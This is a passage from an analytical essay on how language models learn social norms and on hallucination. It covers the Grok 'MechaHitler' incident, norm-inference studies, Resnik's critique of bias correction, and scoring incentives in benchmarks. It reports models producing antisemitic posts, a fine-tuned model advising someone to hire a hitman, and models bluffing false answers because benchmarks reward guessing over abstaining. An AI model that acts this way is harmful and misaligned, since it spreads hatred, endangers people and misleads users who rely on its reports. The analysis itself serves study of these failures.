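Sentiment would not have been an adequate substitute for normativity, because the two labels conflicted for 47 per cent of the 600 sentences the researchers scored for both. They also tried the method with a classifier of toxic comments, on a model they had trained on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. Toxic continuations fell from 70 to 50 per cent with the prompt "black", and from 52 to 32 per cent with "asian". Despite these reductions, the rates were still too high for any company to release a chatbot that produced them.

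### Grok in July 2025

Developers correct current chatbots far more than they did GPT-2, but that correction can still fail. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on the social network X. In early July 2025, xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives with every request. According to PolitiFact, the new prompt included instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, made generalisations about people with Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler" (NPR, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). By that afternoon it appeared to have stopped posting text.

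xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the language model did. The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* quotes its explanation that the update was active for 16 hours, that old code had made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones, and that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The company also experimented with Grok's instructions to find the lines responsible. It named three, which Willison (2025) reproduced. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending the politically correct, another to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the last to reply "just like a human". In August, xAI's head of legal affairs told lawmakers that the episode was "a bug, plain and simple", as Jewish Insider reported.

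Musk gave a different explanation. News From The States quotes him complaining that hours of work on Grok's instructions had not solved the problem because of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Members of Congress suspected much the same. In a letter quoted in Jewish Insider's *Lawmakers demand answers from Musk over antisemitic Grok AI screeds* (2025), they asked why an observer shouldn't trace the posts to Grok's training data and weights, the numbers a model learns during training.

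xAI's explanation accounts for the timing but not for the content. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. They told Grok to write the way people on X write, so the antisemitism must have come from the posts it was answering, from its training text, or from both. This is good evidence for the developers' position, because xAI had weakened the added standard and asked for what was usual in a particular place, and some of what was usual there was vile. It is not clean evidence, since the only published tests are xAI's own and the company had an interest in finding a narrow cause.

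The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper, refers to an earlier episode, in which Grok produced Holocaust denial after an update on 14 May. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised that nobody would be able to change the prompts without review.

### Picking up the norms of a setting

A model told to reflect the tone and context of a post has to infer from examples how people behave in that place. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this with rules they have never seen. Two copies of GPT-5-nano discussed exam questions with a newcomer, Google's Gemma-3 4B. The insiders followed a rule that nobody told the newcomer, such as starting every message with the invented word "gramblix" or writing "velmish" in place of "a". If the newcomer's message broke the rule, the insiders replied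 only "No response." If it complied, they shared their reasoning, which helped the newcomer answer correctly.

The 48 rules were deliberately silly so that no model could have learned them from its training text. Real communities have arbitrary rules too, such as dress codes, and often punish a breach by ignoring the person without explaining why.

A newcomer with only a record of its last ten debates mostly failed to follow the rules, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet. The researchers then added a second model to edit the newcomer's messages before they went out. The simplest editor made each message resemble the insiders', and the edited messages followed the rule about 61 per cent of the time. Another editor had to put the rule into words before applying it. This worked 63 per cent of the time with Gemma 4 31B, but only 12 per cent with GPT-5 Nano and 6 per cent with Qwen3 8B.

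Small changes in the wording of a rule could greatly affect how often messages followed it. With Qwen3 8B as the simple editor, messages started with "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time when the rule required it, but only 2 per cent of the time when the required word was "zorbax".

In another test, individual insiders had habits that the group did not enforce, such as including a particular symbol. The better an editor followed the real rule, the more of these habits it copied. One editor's description of the "rule" included the required symbol and three irrelevant habits.

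Copying everything is a sensible precaution when it has no downside, so Wynn and colleagues tested whether models would copy more selectively when space was limited. They capped the newcomer's messages at 200 words, told both the newcomer and the editor about the cap, and gave the insiders long habits such as opening with a sonnet. Children in comparable experiments copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside. The models did not become more selective, and with Gemma 4 31B both accuracy and compliance fell by more than half. The cap itself may explain part of this drop, since the researchers introduced it together with the longer habits.

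*Reading the Room* is about learning unfamiliar rules, so it doesn't show that models are ignorant of familiar ones. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested norms that models could have read about. In its system, one model writes down the norms that apply to a question, and another uses them to answer it. In the paper's example, a request for sunscreen advice also brings up local expectations about clothing.

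Training for the norm writer, Qwen3.5-9B, started from 610 statements of norms from 124 countries and regions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned these into 1,290 scenes in which somebody is about to act, follows the norm, or breaks it. The norm writer had to infer the norm from the scene. The scenes with violations are meant to keep it from treating whatever people do as the rule, which is roughly the mistake Wynn and colleagues found.

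The main test used 483 SafeWorld questions, each with a list of relevant norms. A judge model, GPT-5.6-Luna, extracted the normative claims from each answer and compared them with the list. Coverage is the percentage of answers with at least one matching claim, and faithfulness is the average percentage of an answer's claims that match. Qwen3.5-4B wrote all the answers below.

| Method | Coverage | Faithfulness |
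|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 52.4 | 31.7 |
| Answer directly, after fine-tuning on example answers | 58.8 | 39.1 |
| Norms first, from Qwen3.5-4B without the special training | 75.4 | 47.3 |
| Norms first, from Qwen3.5-9B without the special training | 72.7 | 43.4 |
| Norms first, from Qwen3.5-9B with the special training | 76.8 | 53.2 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the trained norm writer, but Qwen3.5-4B achieved most of the improvement in coverage without special training, when it wrote both the norms and the answer. The model could state many of these norms, but it often left them out unless asked for them first.

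A human check on 50 of the questions supports this interpretation. Two annotators, who did not know which system wrote each answer, gave the trained system a coverage of 73 per cent. An untrained norm writer with three examples in its prompt scored 75, and direct answers scored 51. The two-point difference between the norm writers could easily be due to chance, so the benefit of the special training remains unproven. The gain in coverage also did not extend to a second set of questions, CultureBank, where direct answers scored 81.3 per cent and the trained system 81.6, although faithfulness rose from 17.2 to 28.1.

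These scores measure agreement with a list. Zhang and colleagues warn that such a system could present a common practice as an obligation. A user who asks about sunscreen also may not want advice on what to wear.

Together, the two papers suggest that models are poor at inferring an unfamiliar rule from other people's reactions but much better at recalling a documented one on request. The norm against praising Hitler is among the best documented, and Grok's instructions had told it to imitate its surroundings, so its failure was probably not due to a lack of knowledge.

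### Resnik's objection to correction

Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, agrees with the developers about the problem but doubts that their solution will work. He starts from the definition of a language model as a probability distribution over texts. The more closely it matches the distribution of human writing, the better the model. Human writing comes from minds that contain stereotypes and prejudices as well as grammar and facts, so a model that predicts this writing well has almost certainly picked up much of what those minds contain, including the prejudices.

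Resnik illustrates the difficulty with three statements about nurses, each of which is true in the United States today:

- Nurses work in healthcare.
- On duty, a nurse will probably be dressed in blue.
- At a formal event, a nurse will probably be in a dress.

Resnik argues that a model trained only on which words occur together has no basis for separating three kinds of association. Being a healthcare worker is part of what "nurse" means. Wearing blue is only a fact about present-day nurses, but nobody minds if a person uses it to guess who in a hospital is a nurse. Most nurses are women, which is also only a fact, but a party guest who used it to guess that the nurse in the room was the woman in the dress and not the man in the suit would give offence, even if he was probably right. "Nurse" appears near "hospital" because of its meaning and near "she" because of how society assigns jobs,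 but in the data both are just patterns of words.

He also proposes a formal measure of harmful bias, which compares a system's outputs with those it would give if it lacked information it shouldn't use, such as a person's sex. As printed, the formula takes the reciprocal of the distance between the two sets of outputs, so a system that ignored sex completely would have infinite harmful bias. This is presumably a mistake, and his argument doesn't depend on it.

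He has several reasons for thinking that RLHF cannot repair the problem. It replaces the biases of a great many writers with those of far fewer raters. Norms also change, sometimes faster than companies release models. And developers deliberately keep the corrected model close to the original during training, because a model that moves too far can produce gibberish that earns high scores. They therefore can't train hard against the prejudices without risking the model's abilities.

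Resnik's main empirical support is a study by Hofmann and colleagues (2024). When they asked corrected models about African Americans directly, the models produced flattering words such as "intelligent" and "ambitious", but their outputs were still prejudiced against people who wrote in African American dialect. Resnik compares correction to squeezing a balloon, which pushes the air somewhere else.

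### How far the objection goes

Resnik admits that he has no formal proof of his conclusion and that it depends on how companies currently build models, including their use of a huge and largely unselected body of text. When a critic asked for evidence that biased models cause real-world harm, Resnik found surprisingly few systematic studies, since researchers had mostly demonstrated bias in artificial tests.

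The best reply is that human writing also records what people disapprove of. People make assumptions about nurses, but they also write complaints about those assumptions, apologies for them and etiquette advice against them. A model trained on this writing could learn which generalisations cause offence. NormCraft is consistent with this reply, although Resnik would not accept it as proof. He argues that a model's answers about a distinction do not indicate whether the distinction governs its other behaviour, and Hofmann and colleagues' results are a good reason to agree with him.

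Some of the evidence avoids that problem, including a study cited in Resnik's own paper. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write malicious computer code, and the models then gave harmful answers on unrelated topics. One suggested that an unhappy wife hire a hitman. Resnik reasonably takes this as a sign of how little anyone understands the effects of fine-tuning. But malicious code and contract killing share almost no vocabulary, so if training on one makes a model more likely to recommend the other, the model has presumably learned something that connects them. The obvious candidate is that people consider both harmful. That is hard to reconcile with Resnik's claim that models cannot tell the bad parts of human thought from the rest.

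Peng and colleagues' classifier also suggests that BERT had already learned something relevant before it was trained to recognise misconduct. After training on a children's comic and a little adjustment, the classifier could identify misconduct in stories set aboard spaceships. The comic was not enough for everyday stories, however. Recognising misconduct is also easier than knowing that one may draw conclusions from a nurse's work clothes but not from her dress.

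Resnik is more convincing when he says that correction will never be complete. Hofmann and colleagues found prejudice where developers had apparently not tested for it, and nobody can list every place to look. But correction can be worthwhile without removing every trace of prejudice. After correction, people found far fewer objectionable sentences in GPT-2's everyday stories, whatever remained inside the model. The balloon comparison would refute this point only if harm always reappeared elsewhere in equal measure, which Resnik doesn't show.

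Resnik suggests designing models that keep the stable meaning of a word separate from what it conveys in a particular context. The meaning of "nurse" includes neither gender nor blue clothing, so such a model could separate both from the word's meaning. But Resnik considers the inference about blue clothing acceptable, so someone would still have to tell the model that it may use that association and not the gender stereotype.

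## The case for counting hallucinations as errors

People disagree about what a model may infer from a nurse's clothes, but a wrong date looks easier to judge. If a chatbot gives someone's birthday as 3 July and the person was born in October, most people would call the answer a mistake. Developers call it a hallucination, and they try to prevent such answers because people act on what they read. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) mentions lawyers who had to pay $5,000 after submitting research with invented legal cases they had believed were real. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) describes answers that would have sent voters to the polls on the wrong early-voting date.

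Whether a false output counts as an error depends on what the user expects. A novelist who wants a birthday for a character is happy with an invented date, but someone who asks for a real person's birthday expects the truth. Calling a false answer a "hallucination" means holding it to that expectation, which is a social norm that nearly everybody shares.

### How the word came into use

The word "hallucination" began as a neutral technical term. In 1999, the computer scientists Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade published a method called "face hallucination", which adds plausible detail to a low-resolution picture of a face. In 2015, Andrej Karpathy used the word in a blog post about a small language model that had produced an incorrect citation link. Researchers in machine translation and summarisation then adopted it for output that strayed from the source text. After OpenAI released ChatGPT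 in late 2022, newspapers applied it to chatbots' false statements in general. Merriam-Webster's 2023 definition, which Kalai and Vempala quote, is "a plausible but false or misleading response" from an AI algorithm.

Because of this history, the field has two standards. A summary has to match its source, while a chatbot's answer to a factual question has to match the world. Norman and colleagues observe that the field still has no single working definition of hallucination. They propose defining it as an unhedged statement that a competent human expert judges to be incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified.

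This definition is much broader than the dictionary's. It includes incoherent text, which is not plausible, and "unverified" covers any statement that cites no source or an inadequate one. Taken literally, the definition would count "Paris" as a hallucination if a chatbot gave that answer without a citation when asked for the capital of France. It would not count a false statement suitably qualified with "possibly".

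### One answer, several verdicts

Which statements count as hallucinations depends on the definition. Suppose a museum leaflet says that the Calder Bridge opened in 1931 and has five arches, when it actually opened in 1932 and has six. A user pastes the leaflet into a chatbot and asks for a description of the bridge. The chatbot answers, "The Calder Bridge opened in 1931 and has six arches. Ada Holm designed it, and it won a national prize." Holm did design the bridge, but it never won a prize.

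| Claim | Compared with the leaflet | Compared with the world |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1931 | Faithful | False |
| It has six arches | Contradicts it | True |
| Ada Holm designed it | Adds to it | True |
| It won a national prize | Adds to it | False |

A test of faithfulness to the source and a test of factual accuracy would both count the prize as a hallucination. The faithfulness test would also count the arches and the designer, while the accuracy test would also count the date.

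Researchers on summarisation divide unfaithful claims further. They call a claim "intrinsic" if it contradicts the source, like the one about the arches, and "extrinsic" if it adds to the source, like those about the designer and the prize. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) instead defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the user's prompt, and an extrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the training data or external reality. Under these definitions, the wrong date is an extrinsic hallucination and the true statement about Ada Holm is not a hallucination. Anyone comparing studies of "extrinsic hallucination" therefore has to check which definition each study uses.

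Following earlier work, Norman and colleagues distinguish false claims that contradict a checkable fact, as the date does, from those that fabricate something to support a statement, as when a model invents a prize to show that a bridge is admired. They consider contradictions the easiest type to identify, which is partly why developers have concentrated on them. A fabricated prize has no entry to look up, so a checker has to establish that it does not exist.

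Kalai and Vempala also distinguish factuality from truthfulness. If every document in the training data wrongly gave 1931 as the opening year, a model that repeated it would be unfactual but truthful in their sense, because its answer would match its training data. They avoid the problem by assuming that the training data contains only facts. Developers can't assume this, and their tests usually penalise a wrong date whatever its origin.

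### How evaluators apply the label

A long answer can contain dozens of statements, so evaluators usually split it up. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) names FActScore, SAFE and FACTS Grounding as evaluations that break an answer into claims and check each one against evidence or a reference document. Hong, Markchom and colleagues (2025), in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, describe one version of the procedure, which they built for a competition to find hallucinated words in model answers in 14 languages:

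1. Software searches the web for reference material, using keywords.
2. A language model (they used Claude) rewrites the answer as claims with a subject, a predicate and an object. The sentence about the designer becomes "Ada Holm – designed – Calder Bridge".
3. The model compares the claims with the references and gives each suspect word a probability of being hallucinated.
4. Words with a probability above 0.5 get the label.

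The competition's organisers had people mark errors in the same answers and scored each system by its overlap with them, which is the number of characters that both marked divided by the number that either marked. Hong and colleagues' best system averaged 0.53. This is better than it sounds, because the overlap can be low even when a person and the software find the same mistake. If the person marks "Ada Holm" and the software marks "Ada Holm designed it", the overlap is only 8 characters out of 20, or 0.4. Much of the disagreement may be about where an error begins and ends. People disagree about this too, and the organisers recorded their marks as probabilities as well as yes-or-no labels.

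Benchmarks of short factual questions avoid the splitting. OpenAI's SimpleQA has 4,326 questions with one correct answer each, and a grader marks every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the bridge's opening year, "1932" is correct, "1931" is incorrect and "I don't know" counts as not attempted. "The early 1930s" is harder to mark because it is true but does not give the year. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger benchmark of this type, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics and a separate category for partial answers. It comes from their company, Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently of the developers.

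Graders need to know the subject. Norman and colleagues wrote 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnosis, with help from a political consultant and a physician. One question was whether joint pain, morning stiffness and swollen fingers meant that the user had psoriatic arthritis. A lay grader could easily accept a fluent yes, while a physician would probably want the answer to mention other conditions with the same symptoms. Norman and colleagues concluded that experts have to help write the questions, not just check the results afterwards, because people outside a field don't know which mistakes matter in it.

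Most benchmarks are too large for experts to mark by hand, so language models do much of the grading. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), these judges tend to prefer longer answers even when they contain errors, and often mark fluent falsehoods as correct. If so, published hallucination rates will tend to be too low, especially for models that write well. The company Vectara has used an automatic detector since 2023 to rank models by how faithfully they summarise documents, but Tamber, Bao and colleagues say in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that limitations in current detection methods led them to develop a second approach there.

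Claim-by-claim checking also has a loophole. *From Refuse to Richness* points out that it doesn't penalize an answer for leaving out information it should have included. A model that described the Calder Bridge only as "a bridge" would pass with no errors.

### Why good prediction produces falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala showed that, for some kinds of fact, a calibrated language model will produce some false statements even if it was trained only on true ones. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in their sense, if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability appear about that often in natural text. Calibration therefore measures agreement with a statistical norm and does not require any particular statement to be true.

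Their example of an arbitrary fact is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because the reviews called it divine. No rule would let anyone work this out from other facts. Suppose a model learns from 1,000 such posts, all true, and 500 of them each describe a lunch that no other post mentions. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next post will describe a new lunch as the share of posts whose lunch appears only once, which here is half.

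A calibrated model has to reflect that chance, so it gives about half of its probability to lunches that it has never encountered. It has no means of separating the unseen lunches that people really ate from the ones that nobody did, and the second group is vastly larger. Nearly all of that half therefore goes to false statements. Kalai and Vempala state the result, slightly simplified, as:

hallucination rate ≥ (facts seen once ÷ n) − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n

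Here n is the number of training documents, F is the number of facts, and H is the number of possible false statements. The last two terms are negligible when the training set is huge and false statements greatly outnumber true ones. The bound holds with at least 99 per cent probability, assuming no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others.

The paper's title is stronger than its conclusion. Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to infer that hallucination is inevitable, because the result covers only calibrated models and developers can make a model less calibrated. They reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. This is suggestive, but the theorem concerns a different kind of calibration from the kind measured on an exam with four options.

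The theorem also doesn't explain some of the most notorious hallucinations. Publications tend to appear many times on the web, in catalogues, CVs and other papers' references, so few of them should appear only once in a model's training data. Kalai and Vempala therefore find no statistical reason for models to invent references, though models have often done so. They also find none for errors in summaries, because a developer could check summaries against their sources and discard the bad ones. Yet Tamber and colleagues report that models frequently add unsupported information or contradict the source document even when given it.

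### From generating text to judging it

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* covers more kinds of error and allows for prompts and for abstention. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid text with the simpler task of judging whether a given text is valid. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training data comes entirely from V. They then imagine a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. To use a language model as the judge, they call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is:

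err ≥ 2 × err(judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

The left side is the share of generated texts that are errors, and err(judging) is the share of test items that the model misjudges. δ is a form of miscalibration, the difference between the shares of generated texts and training texts that fall above the cut-off.

The factor of two comes from the two ways of misjudging a text. An error above the cut-off makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is at least twice as often. The model assigns too little probability to a valid text below the cut-off. If the model is calibrated, the total probability it assigns below the cut-off is about right, but the few valid texts there can account for only a little of it, so the rest falls on errors.

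In the version of the bound with prompts, |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. For example, a question about a birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the ratio is about half a percentage point. If a calibrated model misclassifies 20 per cent of the test items about birthdays, it must give wrong dates at least about 39.5 per cent of the time.

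For facts without any pattern, Kalai and colleagues recover the earlier result about facts seen once:

err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this formula, s is the share of the N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. They summarise the result by saying that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once in the training data, one should expect a base model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The guaranteed minimum is lower and depends on the amount of data. With perfect calibration, it is about 19 per cent for a billion examples and under 8 per cent for a million. They also prove that a calibrated model can come close to the bound, so nobody could raise the bound by much.

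Other errors come from how a model represents text or from mistakes in its training data. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as 2 or 3, although the answer is 1. The model processes the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and answered correctly. Models also repeat mistakes and conspiracy theories from their training text. The theorems deliberately exclude this cause by assuming that the training data is free of errors.

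Kalai and colleagues say their analysis demystifies hallucination, and for base models it largely does. But the mathematics does not establish that a falsehood is an error, because the set E can be any set of plausible texts. Their own example includes both a misspelled greeting and a wrong birthday. A community with different standards could choose a different E, and the theorem would still hold. The reason to include falsehoods in E is that people who ask a question want a true answer. Some philosophers and critics reply that a system that produces falsehoods in this way is not malfunctioning.

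The theorems also allow for models that never hallucinate. A system could combine a fixed list of questions and answers with a calculator and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated and not much use as a language model. Kalai and colleagues also cite theorems on a trade-off between avoiding invalid output and covering the full range of valid output. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, explains that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

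### Points for saying "I don't know"

Even if models can abstain, fine-tuning has not made them do so whenever they should. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to scoring, since most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at someone's birthday then has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, and an abstention has none, so guessing always has the higher expected score. They compare models to students who bluff in exams, except that students also learn outside school that making things up has consequences.

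"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten influential benchmarks, nine of which mark answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. WildBench, the exception, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score below a fair answer that contains some hallucinations.

Their remedy is to print a confidence threshold, t, in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is:

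p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 by mistake.) A guess with a 50 per cent chance of being right is worth 0.5 points under ordinary marking, but −1 under this rule (0.5 − 0.5 × 3).

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Value of answering at 50% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
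|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 | −1 | 0.5 |

Several national exams have penalized wrong answers, including earlier versions of the American SAT. The new element is mainly the instruction that tells the test-taker the penalty. How much a mistake matters depends on the situation, since a wrong guess about an acronym is less serious than a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry. If the test does not state the penalty, a model can't adjust to it, and developers will argue about whether the penalty was fair.

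A revised version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* with an experiment. Four models took SimpleQA, first in the normal way and then with a simple check, in which the model answered each question twice, judged whether its answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. The table gives percentages of all the questions. The figures for wrong answers come from subtracting the published score with a one-point penalty from the score without one.

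| Model | Right, normally | Right, with the check | Wrong, normally | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5, which was already abstaining on a third of the questions. But it also removed some right answers, so every model's accuracy fell, and a developer who cared only about accuracy would leave the check out.

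When the researchers added the scoring rule to the question, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. Abstaining can't help when mistakes carry no penalty, so at a penalty of zero the researchers replaced the check with a procedure that picked the better of two answers. The improvement at zero is therefore less impressive, because choosing between two answers should raise accuracy whether or not the question states a rule.

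Even without the check, stating a one-point penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With penalties of three or nine points, however, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Telling a model the penalty for a mistake evidently does not make it estimate reliably whether it will be right. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model could learn to behave well in tests that state one and still guess in ordinary conversation.

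The incentive they describe is real, but it is harder to show that it explains why hallucinations persist. Their best example compares two OpenAI models. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained far more often and made many fewer errors, though its accuracy was slightly lower. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini later, so the company was evidently willing to give up a little accuracy. Marking schemes probably slow such improvements without preventing them.

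### Hallucination rates in 2026

The newest broad figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version of the benchmark the company launched in October 2026. The company publishes three numbers for each model. Accuracy is the percentage of all questions the model answers correctly. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and runs from −100 to 100, with no deduction for abstaining. The hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all replies that are not correct, including partial answers and abstentions.

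Under that last definition, the hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. It is easy to misread as the share of all replies that are false. If a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 30, its hallucination rate is 10 out of 40, or 25 per cent, although only 10 per cent of its replies were false. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the benchmark in April 2026, at 57 per cent. The website Live in the Future gave the model's hallucination rate as 86 per cent, which means it answered about 37 per cent of all the questions wrongly (86 per cent of the 43 per cent it did not get right).

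In the October version, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, and the second-lowest hallucination rate, at 11 per cent. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4 per cent. The published numbers for Fable 5.1 and Carbon are enough to estimate how each model's replies break down and what each would score under a harsher penalty.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) |
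|---|---|---|
| Right | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Abstained or partly right | 10 | 37 |
| Hallucination rate | 69 | 11 |
| Score if a mistake costs 1 | 46 | 54 |
| Score if a mistake costs 3 | 2 | 45 |

(The first three figures for Carbon add up to 101 because of rounding.) Fable 5.1 gives more right answers, but when it doesn't have the right answer, it gives a false one about two times in three. Carbon usually abstains or gives a partial answer instead. The two would tie if the penalty for a mistake were about half a point, which corresponds to a threshold of roughly 35 per cent. Fable 5.1 is therefore better for someone who wants a best guess for a pub quiz, and Carbon for someone checking the dose of a medicine. However, neither model was answering under a three-point penalty, and Fable 5.1 might abstain more if the question mentioned one.

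A low hallucination rate isn't enough to recommend a model. In June 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined nearly every question. Gemini 4 Argon is a milder case. It has a hallucination rate of 4 per cent and a net score of at most 46, since it is not among the top three, so it must answer fewer than half the questions correctly.

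Leading models have nonetheless improved a great deal in a year. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a positive score and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, had 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The October 2026 version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so the rise from 13 to 54 probably understates the improvement. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the rise, because scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models. The questions are deliberately difficult, so none of these rates indicates what share of everyday answers is false.

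Marking schemes have changed less than the models. AA-Omniscience takes away a point for each wrong answer, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 50 per cent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, covers it together with Vectara's ranking, whereas the previous year's edition said that hallucination benchmarks were struggling to gain traction. But Kalai and colleagues considered a separate hallucination test insufficient, because a developer can do badly on it and still lead the better-known rankings. Artificial Analysis mentions no credit for abstaining in its descriptions of GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, which come from three of the benchmark families that Kalai and colleagues criticised.

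Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal work, comes closer to what they asked for. It has 120 tasks from 24 practice areas, and its current version checks each finished document against the source material. Work that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. This rule is severe for a model that would otherwise pass, but reasonable given the harm invented cases have done to lawyers. However, it gives a model that would fail anyway no reason to avoid inventing material, because admitting a gap that fails the task and inventing a precedent both score zero.

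## Objections to treating hallucination as an error

A benchmark that penalises invented legal precedents is based on the assumption that they are errors. Some critics deny this, because the model was working normally when it produced them. Others agree that false answers are bad, but think the word "hallucination", or the habit of scoring accuracy, directs attention to the wrong problem.

### One process for true and false answers

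*What Large Language Models Know* (2024), an essay in the journal *Critical AI*, argues that false answers are a by-product of how language models represent meaning, not glitches. The linguist Zellig Harris proposed in 1954 that one can infer a word's meaning from the words around it, without considering what it refers to. Linguists call this the distributional hypothesis. On this view, "queen" and "princess" have similar meanings because they appear near similar words.

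The essay explains how engineers turned the idea into software that records which words occur near each other in a large body of text. In "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dogs", a window of two words on each side links "fox" to "quick", "brown", "jumped" and "over". From many such pairs, the program calculates an embedding for each word, which is a list of perhaps 200 numbers. In one published set of embeddings, the words closest to "queen" include "princess", "Elizabeth" and "coronation". The embeddings also support a kind of arithmetic, in which "male" minus "king" plus "queen" comes out near "female".

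Nothing in these numbers connects "queen" to an actual queen. Language models adjust the embeddings to the context of each sentence, but according to the essay they add no information of any other kind. The essay concludes that false sentences follow directly from the design and that true ones are true by accident. It classes the true ones as "unjustified true belief", because the system has none of the means by which people check their claims. (It also describes models as taking their embeddings from a ready-made table. Current models generally learn their own, but since they too learn them largely from text, the argument survives.)

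The best reply is that an answer can fail a standard even when the mechanism has worked properly. A pupil who guesses every answer in a multiple-choice exam produces right and wrong answers by the same process, and there is no fault in the guessing, but the teacher still marks the wrong answers wrong. Whether an answer is an error depends on what the person asking wanted, while a malfunction is a departure from how a device normally works. Kalai and Vempala agree with the essay about the mechanism, since they prove that good prediction leads to falsehoods, but they still treat those falsehoods as a problem to reduce.

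The claim that true answers are accidental is harder to defend. Claude Fable 5.1 correctly answered 68 per cent of the difficult questions in AA-Omniscience without multiple-choice options. Many of the people who wrote its training text were trying to describe the world accurately, so probable statements are often true. Some philosophers hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. By that standard, a model's answers about capital cities would probably count as justified, but its answers about the birthdays of obscure people would not.

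A simple test can also detect differences between right and wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues tried a consistency check on GPT-5 that removed about two-thirds of its wrong answers but only a seventh of its right ones. If the right answers had been accidents, the check should have removed both kinds at roughly the same rate.

The essay is right that there is no broken part to repair, so we shouldn't expect a bug fix to end hallucination. But this is a point about the remedy, and it doesn't settle whether a false answer is an error.

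### Bullshit in Frankfurt's sense

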